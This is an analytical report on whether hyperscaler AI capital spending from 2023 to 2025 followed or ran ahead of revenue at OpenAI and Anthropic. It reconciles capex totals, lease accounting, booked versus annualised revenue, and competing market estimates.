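# How AI capital spending responded to AI revenue, 2023 to 2025

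## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, a few large technology companies raised their capex steeply to build data centres for artificial intelligence. Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, often called hyperscalers, did most of the building. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that their combined capex rose from about $150 billion in 2023 to $381 billion in 2025. Revenue from AI products started from very little and grew faster than capex. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading specialist AI companies, rose from $2.1 billion at the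 start of 2024 to $30 billion at the start of 2026.

AI capital spending and AI revenue both rose from 2023 to 2025. The hyperscalers may have increased spending as revenue came in, or they may have spent in advance because they expected revenue later. Nobody appears to have published a causal estimate of how AI revenue affects capital spending, so an answer has to rely on company accounts, revenue estimates and financing records.

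### Who pays whom

AI revenue starts with end customers. A person pays OpenAI a monthly subscription for ChatGPT, and a business pays Anthropic based on how much it uses the Claude models. "Frontier labs" here means companies whose main business is building leading AI models, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic. Some software firms build products on a lab's model, charge their own users and pay the lab for each use.

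*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that both labs rent most of their computing from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The cloud companies own the buildings and the chips, so a lab's own capex can be very small relative to its revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and capex of $482 million, about 3% of its revenue, according to the prospectus for its stock-market listing (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). Anthropic has since begun to buy some of its own chips, which Tully judges to be a new approach. From 2023 to 2025, the labs sold AI to customers while cloud companies did most of the building. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of the cost of a data centre built by a cloud company.

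Not all AI spending follows this chain. Google and Meta mostly own the chips that their AI divisions use, so there is no rental payment. Many of Meta's chips select the posts and advertisements that its users see, which has little to do with chatbots. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) probably had less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Dividing all hyperscaler capex by the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic therefore compares a broad category of spending with a narrow category of income. Hyperscalers also rent from "neoclouds", younger companies such as CoreWeave that own AI data centres. Wachter and Wachter point out that the hyperscaler records these payments as operating expense, while the neocloud records the chips as capex.

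Money flows in both directions between AI labs and cloud companies. *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, from Ed Zitron's newsletter Where's Your Ed At, reports that Microsoft takes 20% of what OpenAI earns from ChatGPT and its developer platform, bills OpenAI for computing, and gives OpenAI 20% of what Microsoft earns by selling OpenAI's models through its own cloud. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as suppliers, investors, competitors and customers of Anthropic. A cloud company can therefore invest in a lab and receive some of the money back as cloud revenue. That revenue is real in the accounts, but it is weak evidence of what end customers will pay for.

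### One dollar of revenue, followed through the chain

OpenAI's 2025 results make it possible to trace an average dollar of its revenue. Zitron published the results from audited documents in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The Financial Times verified the documents, as Tolomia (2026) also reported in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*. The published figures do not separate subscriptions from other sales, so the average dollar has to stand in for a subscriber's dollar.

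OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion. It spent 57 cents of each dollar on "cost of revenue", the cost of delivering the service, and Microsoft charged 46 of those cents. Some of the 46 cents is probably Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue rather than a charge for computing. The remaining 43 cents amount to a 43% margin. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* put OpenAI's margin after the computing needed to serve users at 25 to 45% for the period of its GPT-5 model, with a central estimate of 30%, so 43% is near the top of that range.

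If Microsoft put all 46 cents into new data centres, about 37 cents would go to the makers of chips and other equipment, and 9 cents would go towards the building and everything else. These amounts are upper limits, because Microsoft first has to pay for electricity and staff.

OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar it earned, including $1.47 on research and development, 44 cents on sales and marketing, and 12 cents on administration. Microsoft charged 81 cents of the research spending, most likely for training models, in Zitron's reading. Altogether, Microsoft billed OpenAI $1.32 for every dollar of OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI still owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year. Customers' payments could not have covered that bill, so OpenAI had to use investors' money. Cloud revenue from a lab therefore includes money from both its users and its investors.

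The mixture changes as a lab grows. In *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, Parekh (2026) calculated from the prospectus that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The figure rose to about 58 cents in the third quarter, based on a ratio that the research firm Sacra reported, and Anthropic mainly blamed $5 billion of expensive short-term computing.

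The order of spending and revenue matters as well as the amounts. Microsoft had to install chips before it could use them to serve subscribers in 2025, so revenue from those subscribers only helps recover the cost of those chips. The dispute is over whether that revenue also led Microsoft to order more.

### Two hypotheses about the spending

The first hypothesis is that firms invest after income arrives. In the simplest version, reinvestment, a firm puts a fairly steady share of its profit back into the business, so capex rises after profit does. In a second version, the accelerator principle, investment follows the growth of sales. Net investment equals *v* × (change in sales), where *v* is the capital needed per dollar of yearly sales. If a firm needs $2 of servers for every $1 of yearly sales and its sales rise from $10 million to $15 million, it has to add $10 million of servers. If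 sales then rise to $18 million the next year, it adds only $6 million, so investment falls by 40% even though sales are still rising. The accelerator does not require profit, since a firm with growing sales can borrow.

On the second hypothesis, firms invest on the income they expect. Wachter and Wachter give a formal version. A firm with productivity *z* and capital *K* produces *z*^(1−α)*K*^α, and it adds capital until the expected return on the last unit equals the yearly cost of holding it:

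E[α(*z*/*K*)^(1−α)] = *r* + δ

Here α is capital's share in production, *r* is the return that investors require, δ is depreciation, and E is an expectation over next year's productivity, which the firm does not know when it commits the money. A firm that sees a boom become more likely starts building straight away. Suppose there is a 50% chance that productivity multiplies by 2.7 within the year, as in Wachter and Wachter, and that α is one third, a textbook value. The firm then wants 78% more capital than a firm that sees no chance of a boom, even though neither has earned any extra money yet.

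Anthropic's contracts are an example of this for an AI lab. The company has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, much of it payable regardless of usage, while many of its customers can cut back or leave with little notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Its own contracted future sales were about $10.8 billion in June 2026. A cloud company counts Anthropic's commitment to it as backlog, meaning contracted sales that it has not yet delivered. A hyperscaler that builds to fill a signed order has stronger evidence of demand than a forecast, but it has no income from the order yet and depends on the lab being able to pay.

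The hypotheses lead to different predictions:

| | Reinvested profit | Accelerator | Expected income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Capex rises after AI profit does | Capex rises after AI sales speed up, and drops when they slow | Capex rises before sales, on news about future demand |
| Financing | Cash from operations | Cash or debt, in line with current sales | Cash at first; debt, new shares and long leases once spending outgrows cash flow |
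| Differences between firms | Firms with the most AI profit raise capex most | Firms with the largest gains in AI sales raise capex most | Firms with little AI revenue may spend as heavily as the rest |

None of these tests is conclusive. Managers base their expectations partly on recent sales, so a strong quarter can push up capex even at a firm that invests entirely on expected income. Shortages also make the timing harder to interpret. If a lab can't serve more customers until it gets more chips, capex comes before revenue because the spending makes the revenue possible.

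Financing is hard to interpret because the hyperscalers already had large profits from advertising, shopping and ordinary software. The major AI companies paid for their investment almost entirely from retained earnings until late 2025, when capex began to exceed operating cash flow and they raised over $100 billion of new debt, according to the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics (2026). Those earnings included income from outside AI, such as profit from search advertising. Both a firm that reinvests out of habit and a firm betting on a new market would spend that profit on data centres.

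These older businesses are also so large that reinvestment alone would make capex respond only slightly to AI revenue. According to figures quoted by Where's Your Ed At, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the fiscal year ending June 2026, about 7% of its total. If Microsoft invested a fixed share of its revenue, a 1% rise in OpenAI's payments would raise its capex by about 0.07%. Any much stronger response would have to come through the accelerator or expectations.

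Comparisons between firms look more promising. Meta is the useful case because it earns its money from advertising rather than from renting out computing. But even at Meta, AI can improve recommendations and so bring in advertising revenue that no one labels as AI revenue.

### Three measures

The simplest measure is the capex-to-revenue ratio, capex divided by AI revenue in the same year. The marginal ratio is the extra yearly capex divided by the extra yearly AI revenue between two dates. The observed elasticity compares growth rates:

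observed elasticity = ln(capex₁/capex₀) ÷ ln(revenue₁/revenue₀)

These measures can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A group of firms has capex of $100 billion in one year and $200 billion two years later, while AI revenue grows from $2 billion to $16 billion. The capex-to-revenue ratio falls from 50 to 12.5. The marginal ratio is 100/14, or about $7 of extra capex per extra dollar of revenue. The observed elasticity is ln 2/ln 8, or exactly one third. Capex is still 12.5 times revenue at the end of the period, even though it only doubled while revenue grew eightfold. When revenue is growing, the elasticity is below one whenever the marginal ratio is below the starting capex-to-revenue ratio, as 7 is below 50 here. A high capex-to-revenue ratio does not prove a loss, because servers bought in one year bring in revenue for several years.

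The elasticity depends heavily on what counts as AI spending. Baseline capex is the spending that would have occurred without the AI boom. Suppose it is $90 billion in each year, for warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud services. AI capex then rises from $10 billion to $110 billion, and the elasticity becomes ln 11/ln 8, or about 1.15, which means that spending grew faster than revenue. The marginal ratio stays at 7 because a constant baseline drops out of the subtraction. The same problem arises in real accounts, where Wachter and Wachter note that the roughly $150 billion a year of 2022 and 2023 included retail logistics and older cloud services.

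### Why the size of the link matters

You and Bye describe a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, revenue pays for more computing, and computing makes better AI. Economic models of AI growth express this loop mathematically. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, part of the economy's output goes back into AI investment. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues multiply three elasticities: output with respect to AI capabilities, computing investment with respect to output, and capabilities with respect to computing. If the product exceeds one, progress speeds up with no further push from outside. "Output" can mean a whole economy's GDP or one AI firm's revenue.

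Cunningham and colleagues assume a value of one for the middle link, from output to computing investment. This value can determine whether the loop can sustain an acceleration by itself. If the other two links multiply to 0.8, a middle link of one gives the loop a strength of 0.8, which is not enough. A middle link of 1.5 gives a strength of 1.2, which is enough, and a middle link of one third gives only 0.27.

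The relevant number is the feedback strength, the percentage rise in AI investment *caused* by a 1% rise in AI revenue. Cunningham and colleagues define an elasticity in this causal sense, with other inputs held fixed. The observed elasticity does not control for other influences. For example, a better model can raise a lab's sales and its suppliers' expectations in the same month, so investment and revenue would rise together even if sales had no effect on investment.

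## How much was spent: building the capital expenditure series

Any estimate of the link between spending and revenue needs a capex figure for each year, and the published totals for 2025 run from $381 billion to nearly $500 billion. US accounting rules require companies to report the cash they pay for property and equipment, but the rules do not define "capital expenditure", so managers choose what to include. Wachter and Wachter traced each firm's figure to a line in its annual report. Their series, in billions of dollars, is as follows:

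| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 |

Spending barely changed between 2022 and 2023, then rose 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025. Amazon contributed $79 billion of the $231 billion increase from 2023 to 2025, Alphabet $59 billion, Meta $44 billion, Microsoft $37 billion and Oracle $12 billion. Microsoft's share looks small for OpenAI's main supplier of computing, mostly because of accounting.

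### Why the totals disagree

Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* puts the same five firms' 2025 spending at close to $500 billion. *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, on Charles Fitzgerald's blog Platformonomics, gives $251 billion for 2024 and $416 billion for 2025, excluding Oracle. Fitzgerald's total for four firms is higher than Wachter and Wachter's total for five, almost entirely because he puts Microsoft at $118 billion and they put it at $65 billion.

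Leases explain part of that gap. In a finance lease, a company can use a building or server immediately and pays for it over many years, much as if it had borrowed to buy it. Little cash changes hands at signing, so a data series based on cash payments mostly leaves out the new capacity. Epoch AI therefore adds new finance leases to cash spending, although it uses cash alone when it compares capex with operating cash flow.

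Microsoft's results for July to September 2025 suggest that Epoch AI does not count most of the company's finance leases twice. The filed figure was $19.4 billion, while Microsoft's own broader total was roughly $35 billion, according to Quartz. The gap of nearly $16 billion is hard to explain unless the filed figure leaves out most of the leases. Wachter and Wachter, however, describe the filed figure as already including finance leases "paid in cash", which might mean that some are counted twice. For 2025 as a whole, Platformonomics counts $29 billion of finance leases at Microsoft.

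Differences in financial years explain most of the rest. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May. Wachter and Wachter's 2025 column therefore omits the $49 billion in cash that Microsoft spent in the second half of 2025. Their 2026 column uses calendar years, or close to it, so the forecast rise of 98% compares different periods. A rough correction using the quarterly figures in their appendix puts calendar 2025 spending at about $83 billion for Microsoft and about $35 billion for Oracle. This raises the total for the five firms to about $413 billion and lowers the forecast growth for 2026 to about 83%.

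Adding leases of $29 billion at Microsoft and about $3 billion at Amazon brings the 2025 total to roughly $445 billion. Epoch AI estimates that capex grew 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%. If that trend continued, capex would reach $770 billion in 2026, which implies a similar total for 2025 of about $450 billion ($770 billion divided by 1.72). The three counts largely agree once they cover the same firms, months and leases.

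All three include spending that has nothing to do with data centres. Amazon owns warehouses, delivery vehicles and a satellite network, and its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for only $96.5 billion of the company's $134.7 billion in capex in 2025. Fitzgerald says the most common error in such counts is treating all of Amazon's capex as AWS spending, which overstates Amazon's data-centre investment that year by almost $40 billion.

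The counts also leave out some AI data centres. Wachter and Wachter list five other builders: the neoclouds CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda, and Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Together the five spent about $4 billion in 2023, $17 billion in 2024 and $41 billion in 2025. (The paper's main text gives $38 billion for 2025, but its figures for the individual firms add up to $41 billion.) CoreWeave alone spent $21.5 billion in 2025, including equipment that its suppliers financed. The figures for Crusoe and Lambda are less reliable because neither company publishes audited accounts.

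Other projects stay off the hyperscalers' books. Meta put its $27 billion Hyperion data centre project in Louisiana into a separate company, of which it owns 20%. It will pay to use the data centres and record the payments as operating expense. Some of Oracle's customers pay for chips in advance or bring their own, and Oracle's reported capex excludes this equipment. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the computing equipment going into Oracle's data centres could be worth 1.3 to 2 times its reported capex at the peak of construction. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Capex totals for these firms therefore leave out a good part of the world's AI investment, though that share has been shrinking.

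### Separating AI from other spending

None of the five firms reports how much of its capex goes to AI. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, explain why outsiders find it hard to work out. The large firms combine many lines of business in one set of accounts, and national statistics usually capture only a broad technology sector. Three workarounds are available, and they give very different answers (in billions of dollars):

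| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-firm capex minus a $155 billion baseline | −5 | 71 | 226 |
| 75% of five-firm capex | 113 | 170 | 286 |
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue, all buyers | 47.5 | 115.3 | 131.4 (nine months) |

Subtracting a fixed baseline assumes that ordinary spending would have stayed at its 2022 level, which Wachter and Wachter put at $155 billion. But the 2022 total already included some AI spending, and ordinary spending can grow. Amazon's capex outside AWS rose from about $30 billion in 2024 to $38 billion in 2025, and a fixed baseline counts that increase as AI spending. If the whole baseline had grown by 10% a year, it would have reached $206 billion in 2025, leaving $175 billion for AI instead of $226 billion. The treatment of leases matters about as much. Subtracting a 2022 baseline calculated in a similar way from the $445 billion total gives about $285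 billion.

The 75% share comes from CreditSights, a credit research firm, as Silicon Canals reports. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) uses the same share to attribute $450 billion of expected 2026 capex to AI. CreditSights made the estimate for 2026, and it agrees fairly well with the baseline method for that year, which subtracts $155 billion from $755 billion and leaves 79% of the total. The share makes no sense for 2023, because it would mean that the five firms spent $113 billion on AI, more than twice what Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, earned from all its data-centre customers.

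The method of estimating AI capex has a large effect on its measured growth, and so on the observed elasticity. Subtracting the baseline shows AI capex more than tripling between 2024 and 2025, while applying a constant share shows it rising by 69%.

Chip sales avoid the problem of warehouses and offices. Epoch AI tracks Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which covers AI chips and the networking that connects them, by financial years that end in January. Nvidia's buyers include Chinese firms, neoclouds and ordinary businesses, so its sales don't measure hyperscaler spending. They also leave out buildings, power equipment and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. A wider count by the market research firm IDC put worldwide spending on AI servers and storage at $86 billion in the third quarter of 2025, including $84 billion on servers, according to EMSNow's *AI Infrastructure Spending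 Reached a Record $86B in Q3 2025* (2026).

A reasonable range for the five firms' AI capex in 2025 is about $225 billion to $290 billion. For 2023, chip sales are a better guide than the baseline method, which gives a negative number and no growth rate.

### The change in mix in 2023

The five-firm total for 2023 obscures the start of the AI build-out, partly because Microsoft's accounting year differs from the calendar year. Platformonomics reports that Microsoft's capex, including leases, rose 45% in calendar 2023, compared with 18% in the annual reports. With Platformonomics' growth rates for Microsoft, the five-firm total is about $159 billion in 2022 and $163 billion in 2023, which is still almost flat.

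Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $3.6 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2023, according to Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA's Data Center 'Tipping Point' Tempts A.I. Brink with Cloud Giants*. A year later it was $18.4 billion, up 409% according to the company's results. Over the full financial year, data-centre revenue more than tripled, from $15.0 billion to $47.5 billion. NVIDIA (2024) named large cloud providers among the sources of demand.

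Nvidia's customers spent $32.5 billion more on its data-centre products in a year when the five hyperscalers' total capex hardly moved. If the hyperscalers made half of those extra purchases, they would have cut their other capex by $12 billion to $21 billion, depending on how one counts Microsoft. The firm-level record supports such a shift. AWS and Meta both reduced capex in 2023, Meta while redirecting its plans towards AI. Google held spending flat and skipped its usual replacement of old equipment. Anyone who looks only at total capex would date the build-out to 2024, about a year too late.

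### Dollars and computing power

Capex is also an incomplete measure of how much computing the money bought. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after adjusting for inflation. Its central estimate of the price of an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, falls from about $30,700 in 2023 to $25,600 in 2025. Newer chips cost more, at $38,000 to $49,000 for a GB300, but perform much more computation.

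Computing power has grown faster than spending because each dollar buys more of it. Epoch AI reports that new AI computing capacity sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Capex growth of 72% and a 49% gain in performance per dollar together imply growth of about 2.6-fold, close to the 2.5-fold figure. The match is partly coincidence, since capex includes buildings and is not adjusted for inflation, but it suggests that higher spending accounted for somewhat more than half of the growth and better chips for the rest. The split was different in 2023, when Nvidia's revenue from computing products grew about 3.4-fold, so a large part of that year's sixfold growth came from the move to the H100.

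Component prices have also risen, so some of the growth in 2026 spending pays for the same equipment at a higher price. Memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Meta gave higher component prices as one reason for raising its 2026 capex forecast by $10 billion.

Dollars are the right unit for studying how a company responds to income, because a company decides how much money to commit. Modeling AI progress requires a measure of computing power instead, and neither series can be used in place of the other without adjusting for prices.

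### From order to working capacity

A hyperscaler's capex for a given quarter reflects decisions it made months or years before. It first signs contracts with chip suppliers, builders and power companies, but these commitments don't yet count as capex. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that at the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of obligations that included leases yet to begin. The five hyperscalers together had committed more than $3 trillion over the coming years, according to *شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى تخصص 3 تريليونات دولار للإنفاق على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), from the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. These commitments are a poor forecast of any single year's capex because they mix purchases due soon with contracts that run for many years.

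For manufacturing, the next stage, Epoch AI assumes 12 weeks to make the processor and 8 weeks for the memory and packaging. The buyer may then take some time to pay after delivery. Microsoft's unpaid bills for property and equipment rose by about $16 billion in the second half of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that Microsoft's physical assets grew by $68 billion over those six months, while it paid $49 billion in cash. Servers and other IT equipment made up 57% of the growth and buildings 39%. A series based on cash payments records much of this equipment in 2026, after it had arrived.

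Buildings take much longer to acquire than chips. By March 2026, Microsoft had signed $196.6 billion of leases, mainly for data centres, that had not yet started, up from $92.7 billion nine months earlier. Some start as late as its 2031 financial year. Meta has agreed to lease two data-centre projects in which it owns a 20% share, but its payments start only in 2028 for the one in Texas and 2029 for the one in Louisiana. Platformonomics points out that even Google and Amazon, with data centres around the world and experienced purchasing teams, needed more than a year after ChatGPT's launch to speed up their building noticeably.

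After equipment arrives, it still takes time to put into use. In its largest regions, Microsoft nearly halved the time between a chip's arrival and first use during the year to June 2026, BTW Media reports, yet demand still exceeded supply. Late delivery can lower capex as well as delay revenue. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its expected spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Capex can therefore fall because of a construction delay rather than weaker demand, or jump because of an order placed a year or more earlier.

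### Spending so far in 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Goldman (2026). In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. Including finance leases, they spent more than $515 billion in the first nine months, about a quarter more than in all of 2025.

Some of the growth was outside data centres. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, including $51.1 billion (65%) on AWS. The remaining $27.6 billion is nearly three-quarters of the $38 billion that Amazon spent outside AWS in all of 2025, so correcting for warehouses, satellites and other projects matters more in 2026 than before.

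The four companies' forecasts for the full year total $720 billion to $740 billion. Adding Wachter and Wachter's $65 billion for Oracle gives roughly $785 billion to $805 billion for all five. In July, FactSet (2026) put analysts' estimates at more than $690 billion, noting that Microsoft's own forecast is higher because it includes items such as finance leases. To reach even $720 billion, the four companies would have to spend about $205 billion in the last quarter of 2026, nearly as much as in their record third quarter.

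## How much AI revenue there was: disclosures, estimates and double counting

Large technology firms publish their capex every quarter, but they don't have to report AI revenue separately. OpenAI and Anthropic were private from 2023 to 2025, and the hyperscalers sell AI alongside many older products. Published estimates of AI revenue or spending in 2025 therefore range from $37 billion to nearly $1.5 trillion. OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales are the best starting point, because they come mostly from people and businesses that chose to pay for AI.

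### Sales at OpenAI and Anthropic

You and Bye put the labs' combined annualised revenue at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. The August 2026 figure includes about $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic, whose revenue was a fifth of OpenAI's at the start of 2025.

Annualised revenue is usually one month's sales multiplied by 12. A lab that sells $1 billion of services in December has annualised revenue of $12 billion, even if it sold only $6 billion over the whole year. The revenue it books for the year is the $6 billion. The gap is wide when sales grow this fast, as the labs' figures show (in billions of dollars):

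| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, booked over the year | 1.0 | 3.7 | 13.1 |
| Anthropic, booked over the year | 0.04 | 0.39 | 4.6 |
| Both, booked over the year | 1.0 | 4.1 | 17.7 |
| Both, annualised at the end of the year | 2.1 | 6.5 | 30 |

Anthropic's booked figures come from its prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's 2025 figure comes from the audited documents that Zitron published, and its earlier figures from press reports. At the end of 2025, the annualised total was 70% higher than the revenue booked that year. The choice of measure makes less difference to growth. From 2023 to 2025, booked revenue rose 17-fold and annualised revenue rose 14-fold.

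Epoch AI compiles the annualised series from official announcements, executives' remarks and journalists who have spoken to insiders or seen internal documents. It rates each figure as "confident" or "likely" and warns that no single one is completely reliable. Some reports give "annual recurring revenue", which leaves out one-off sales, and Epoch AI calculates some of the other figures by multiplying a quarter's revenue by four. For an earlier estimate, Epoch AI assumed that a reported figure could be wrong by 30% in either direction. It found no report of Anthropic's revenue between October 2023, when the annualised figure was $100 million, and January 2025, when it was $875 million.

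The leaks do not seem to have exaggerated sales, judging by Anthropic's prospectus and OpenAI's accounts. Steady growth between those two reports would have given Anthropic revenue of about $405 million in 2024, and it booked $386 million. For 2025, Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $5 billion by July, and You and Bye put it at $9 billion at the end of the year. Steady growth between those points implies an average annualised rate of $6.5 billion to $6.8 billion in the second half, and Anthropic's booked revenue for that period was equivalent to $6.8 billion a year. The same calculation for OpenAI gives about $11.5 billion for 2025, somewhat less than the $13.1 billion in its accounts.

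People can still misread annualised figures. Where's Your Ed At complained in 2025 that they were leading readers to expect more than $10 billion of revenue that year at OpenAI and more than $4 billion at Anthropic. The warning about the method was sound, but sales grew so quickly that both companies passed those amounts.

The start of the series is less certain than the end. Epoch AI's earlier table puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $1.6 billion in the last days of 2023. Adding the $100 million reported for Anthropic that October gives a starting total of $1.7 billion instead of $2.1 billion. From that lower start, the total grew almost 18-fold over the next two years instead of 14-fold.

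### Gross and net booking

In September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills put the figure at $50 billion and attributed the difference to an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's accounting method (*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI account differently for sales through a cloud company. Under accounting rules, a seller that controls the service and has to deliver it is the "principal" and books the full price. A seller that only helps to arrange the sale books its share. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic books $100 and records the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI books only its share of some partner sales. When Microsoft sold OpenAI's models through its own cloud and passed on 20%,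 a $100 sale added $20 to OpenAI's revenue.

Booking cloud sales gross made little difference to Anthropic's 2025 total. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, 龙's Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting on the draft prospectus, puts Anthropic's sales through Amazon and Google at $2.16 billion in 2025, or 47% of its revenue, up from 11% in 2023 and 32% in 2024. The two cloud companies kept about $351 million of those sales, or 16 cents per dollar. Booking the sales net would have lowered Anthropic's 2025 revenue by about 8%. OpenAI told investors that gross booking inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. That was not true of 2025, but it could be true of 2026. If the cloud companies' share of sales and their fees stayed the same, they would receive about $5 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion in annualised revenue.

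OpenAI's method leaves out much more. In *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, a self-published comparison of market estimates, Dubach (2026) estimates that Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models at a rate of about $11 billion a year in early 2026. If OpenAI booked 20% of that, the lab series left out almost $9 billion a year that customers spent on OpenAI's models. The series therefore underestimates what customers paid for the two labs' models.

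A smaller problem with the $105 billion combined total for August 2026 is that OpenAI's $40 billion still included Microsoft sales, although OpenAI had stopped receiving a share of them around April, according to *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI's finance chief said that annualised revenue grew 70% between the end of June and the end of September, when it was just under $50 billion. If it grew at a steady rate, it was about $38 billion in mid-August, so the combined total was 2% or 3% too high.

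### What the hyperscalers disclosed

Microsoft gave the clearest figures. On its results call for the quarter ending in September 2024, it said its AI business would pass $10 billion in annualised revenue in the next quarter. In January 2025, it put the figure at more than $13 billion, up 175% in a year, which implies about $4.7 billion at the end of 2023. The figure covers the whole AI business, including Copilot assistants and the models Microsoft sells through Azure, its cloud platform.

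On the same call, Microsoft gave a narrower measure without a dollar amount. Tunguz (2025) quotes the company as saying that AI services grew 157% and contributed 13 percentage points of Azure's 31% growth. Those numbers imply that AI services rose from about 8% of Azure's revenue to about 16% in a year. Dubach describes the $13 billion as Azure AI revenue growing 157%, which combines two disclosures with different scopes. According to Dubach, Microsoft's AI business had reached an annualised $37 billion by early 2026, nearly three times its level in late 2024. The two labs' revenue more than quadrupled in 2025 alone.

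Dubach gives an annualised $15 billion of AI revenue at Amazon's AWS by early 2026. He also cites a rate of more than $20 billion for the chips that Amazon designs itself. Adding the two figures would probably count some revenue twice, because AWS customers rent those chips.

Dubach found no dollar figures for AI revenue at Google's cloud business, Meta or Oracle. He estimates that they and several software companies, including SAP and Snowflake, together have $15 billion to $25 billion of undisclosed yearly AI revenue. Only four of the 68 companies in his survey report AI revenue as a separate line in their US filings: the chip sellers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, and the neocloud CoreWeave.

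Reported AI revenue can be an internal transfer. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI lab, reported revenue equivalent to $1.9 billion for 2023, but Epoch AI points out that other parts of Alphabet paid it that money for research. Epoch AI instead estimated DeepMind's sales to outside customers from web traffic and app use. It assumed that revenue per user could be five times higher or lower than at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the estimate is very rough.

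The largest gap in disclosure is in advertising. Google uses its models to write the AI Overviews that appear above search results, and Meta builds its models into its social networks. Neither company has published how much advertising income AI adds. Epoch AI says this added income might be much larger than DeepMind's sales to outside customers. Even a 1% increase on $100 billion of advertising would be worth $1 billion, more than twice Anthropic's revenue for 2024.

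Leaving this income out makes capex look larger relative to AI revenue than it was. It probably also exaggerates the growth of AI revenue. Google and Meta were already using AI to choose advertisements before ChatGPT, so their income from AI-chosen advertisements started from a higher level and is unlikely to have grown 17-fold in two years.

### Why the 2025 totals differ so much

Dubach compares four totals for 2025. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at US businesses. The research firms IDC and Gartner estimated the market from the top down. Dubach himself added up what AI sellers had disclosed.

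| Estimate | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | $37 billion | US businesses' spending on generative AI |
| Dubach | $100–135 billion | Sellers' AI revenue worldwide, minus chips and known overlaps |
| IDC | $307 billion | Software, services and some hardware for every kind of AI |
| Gartner | $1,478 billion | A wider count that includes servers, chips, phones and PCs |

The estimate from Menlo Ventures, which *Anthropic IPO Preview* identifies as an investor in Anthropic, leaves out consumers, other countries, chips, running models in the cloud, and AI features inside existing software. IDC's total includes older kinds of AI, such as software that predicts sales, and the consultants who install it. Generative AI made up only about 17% of that total in 2024.

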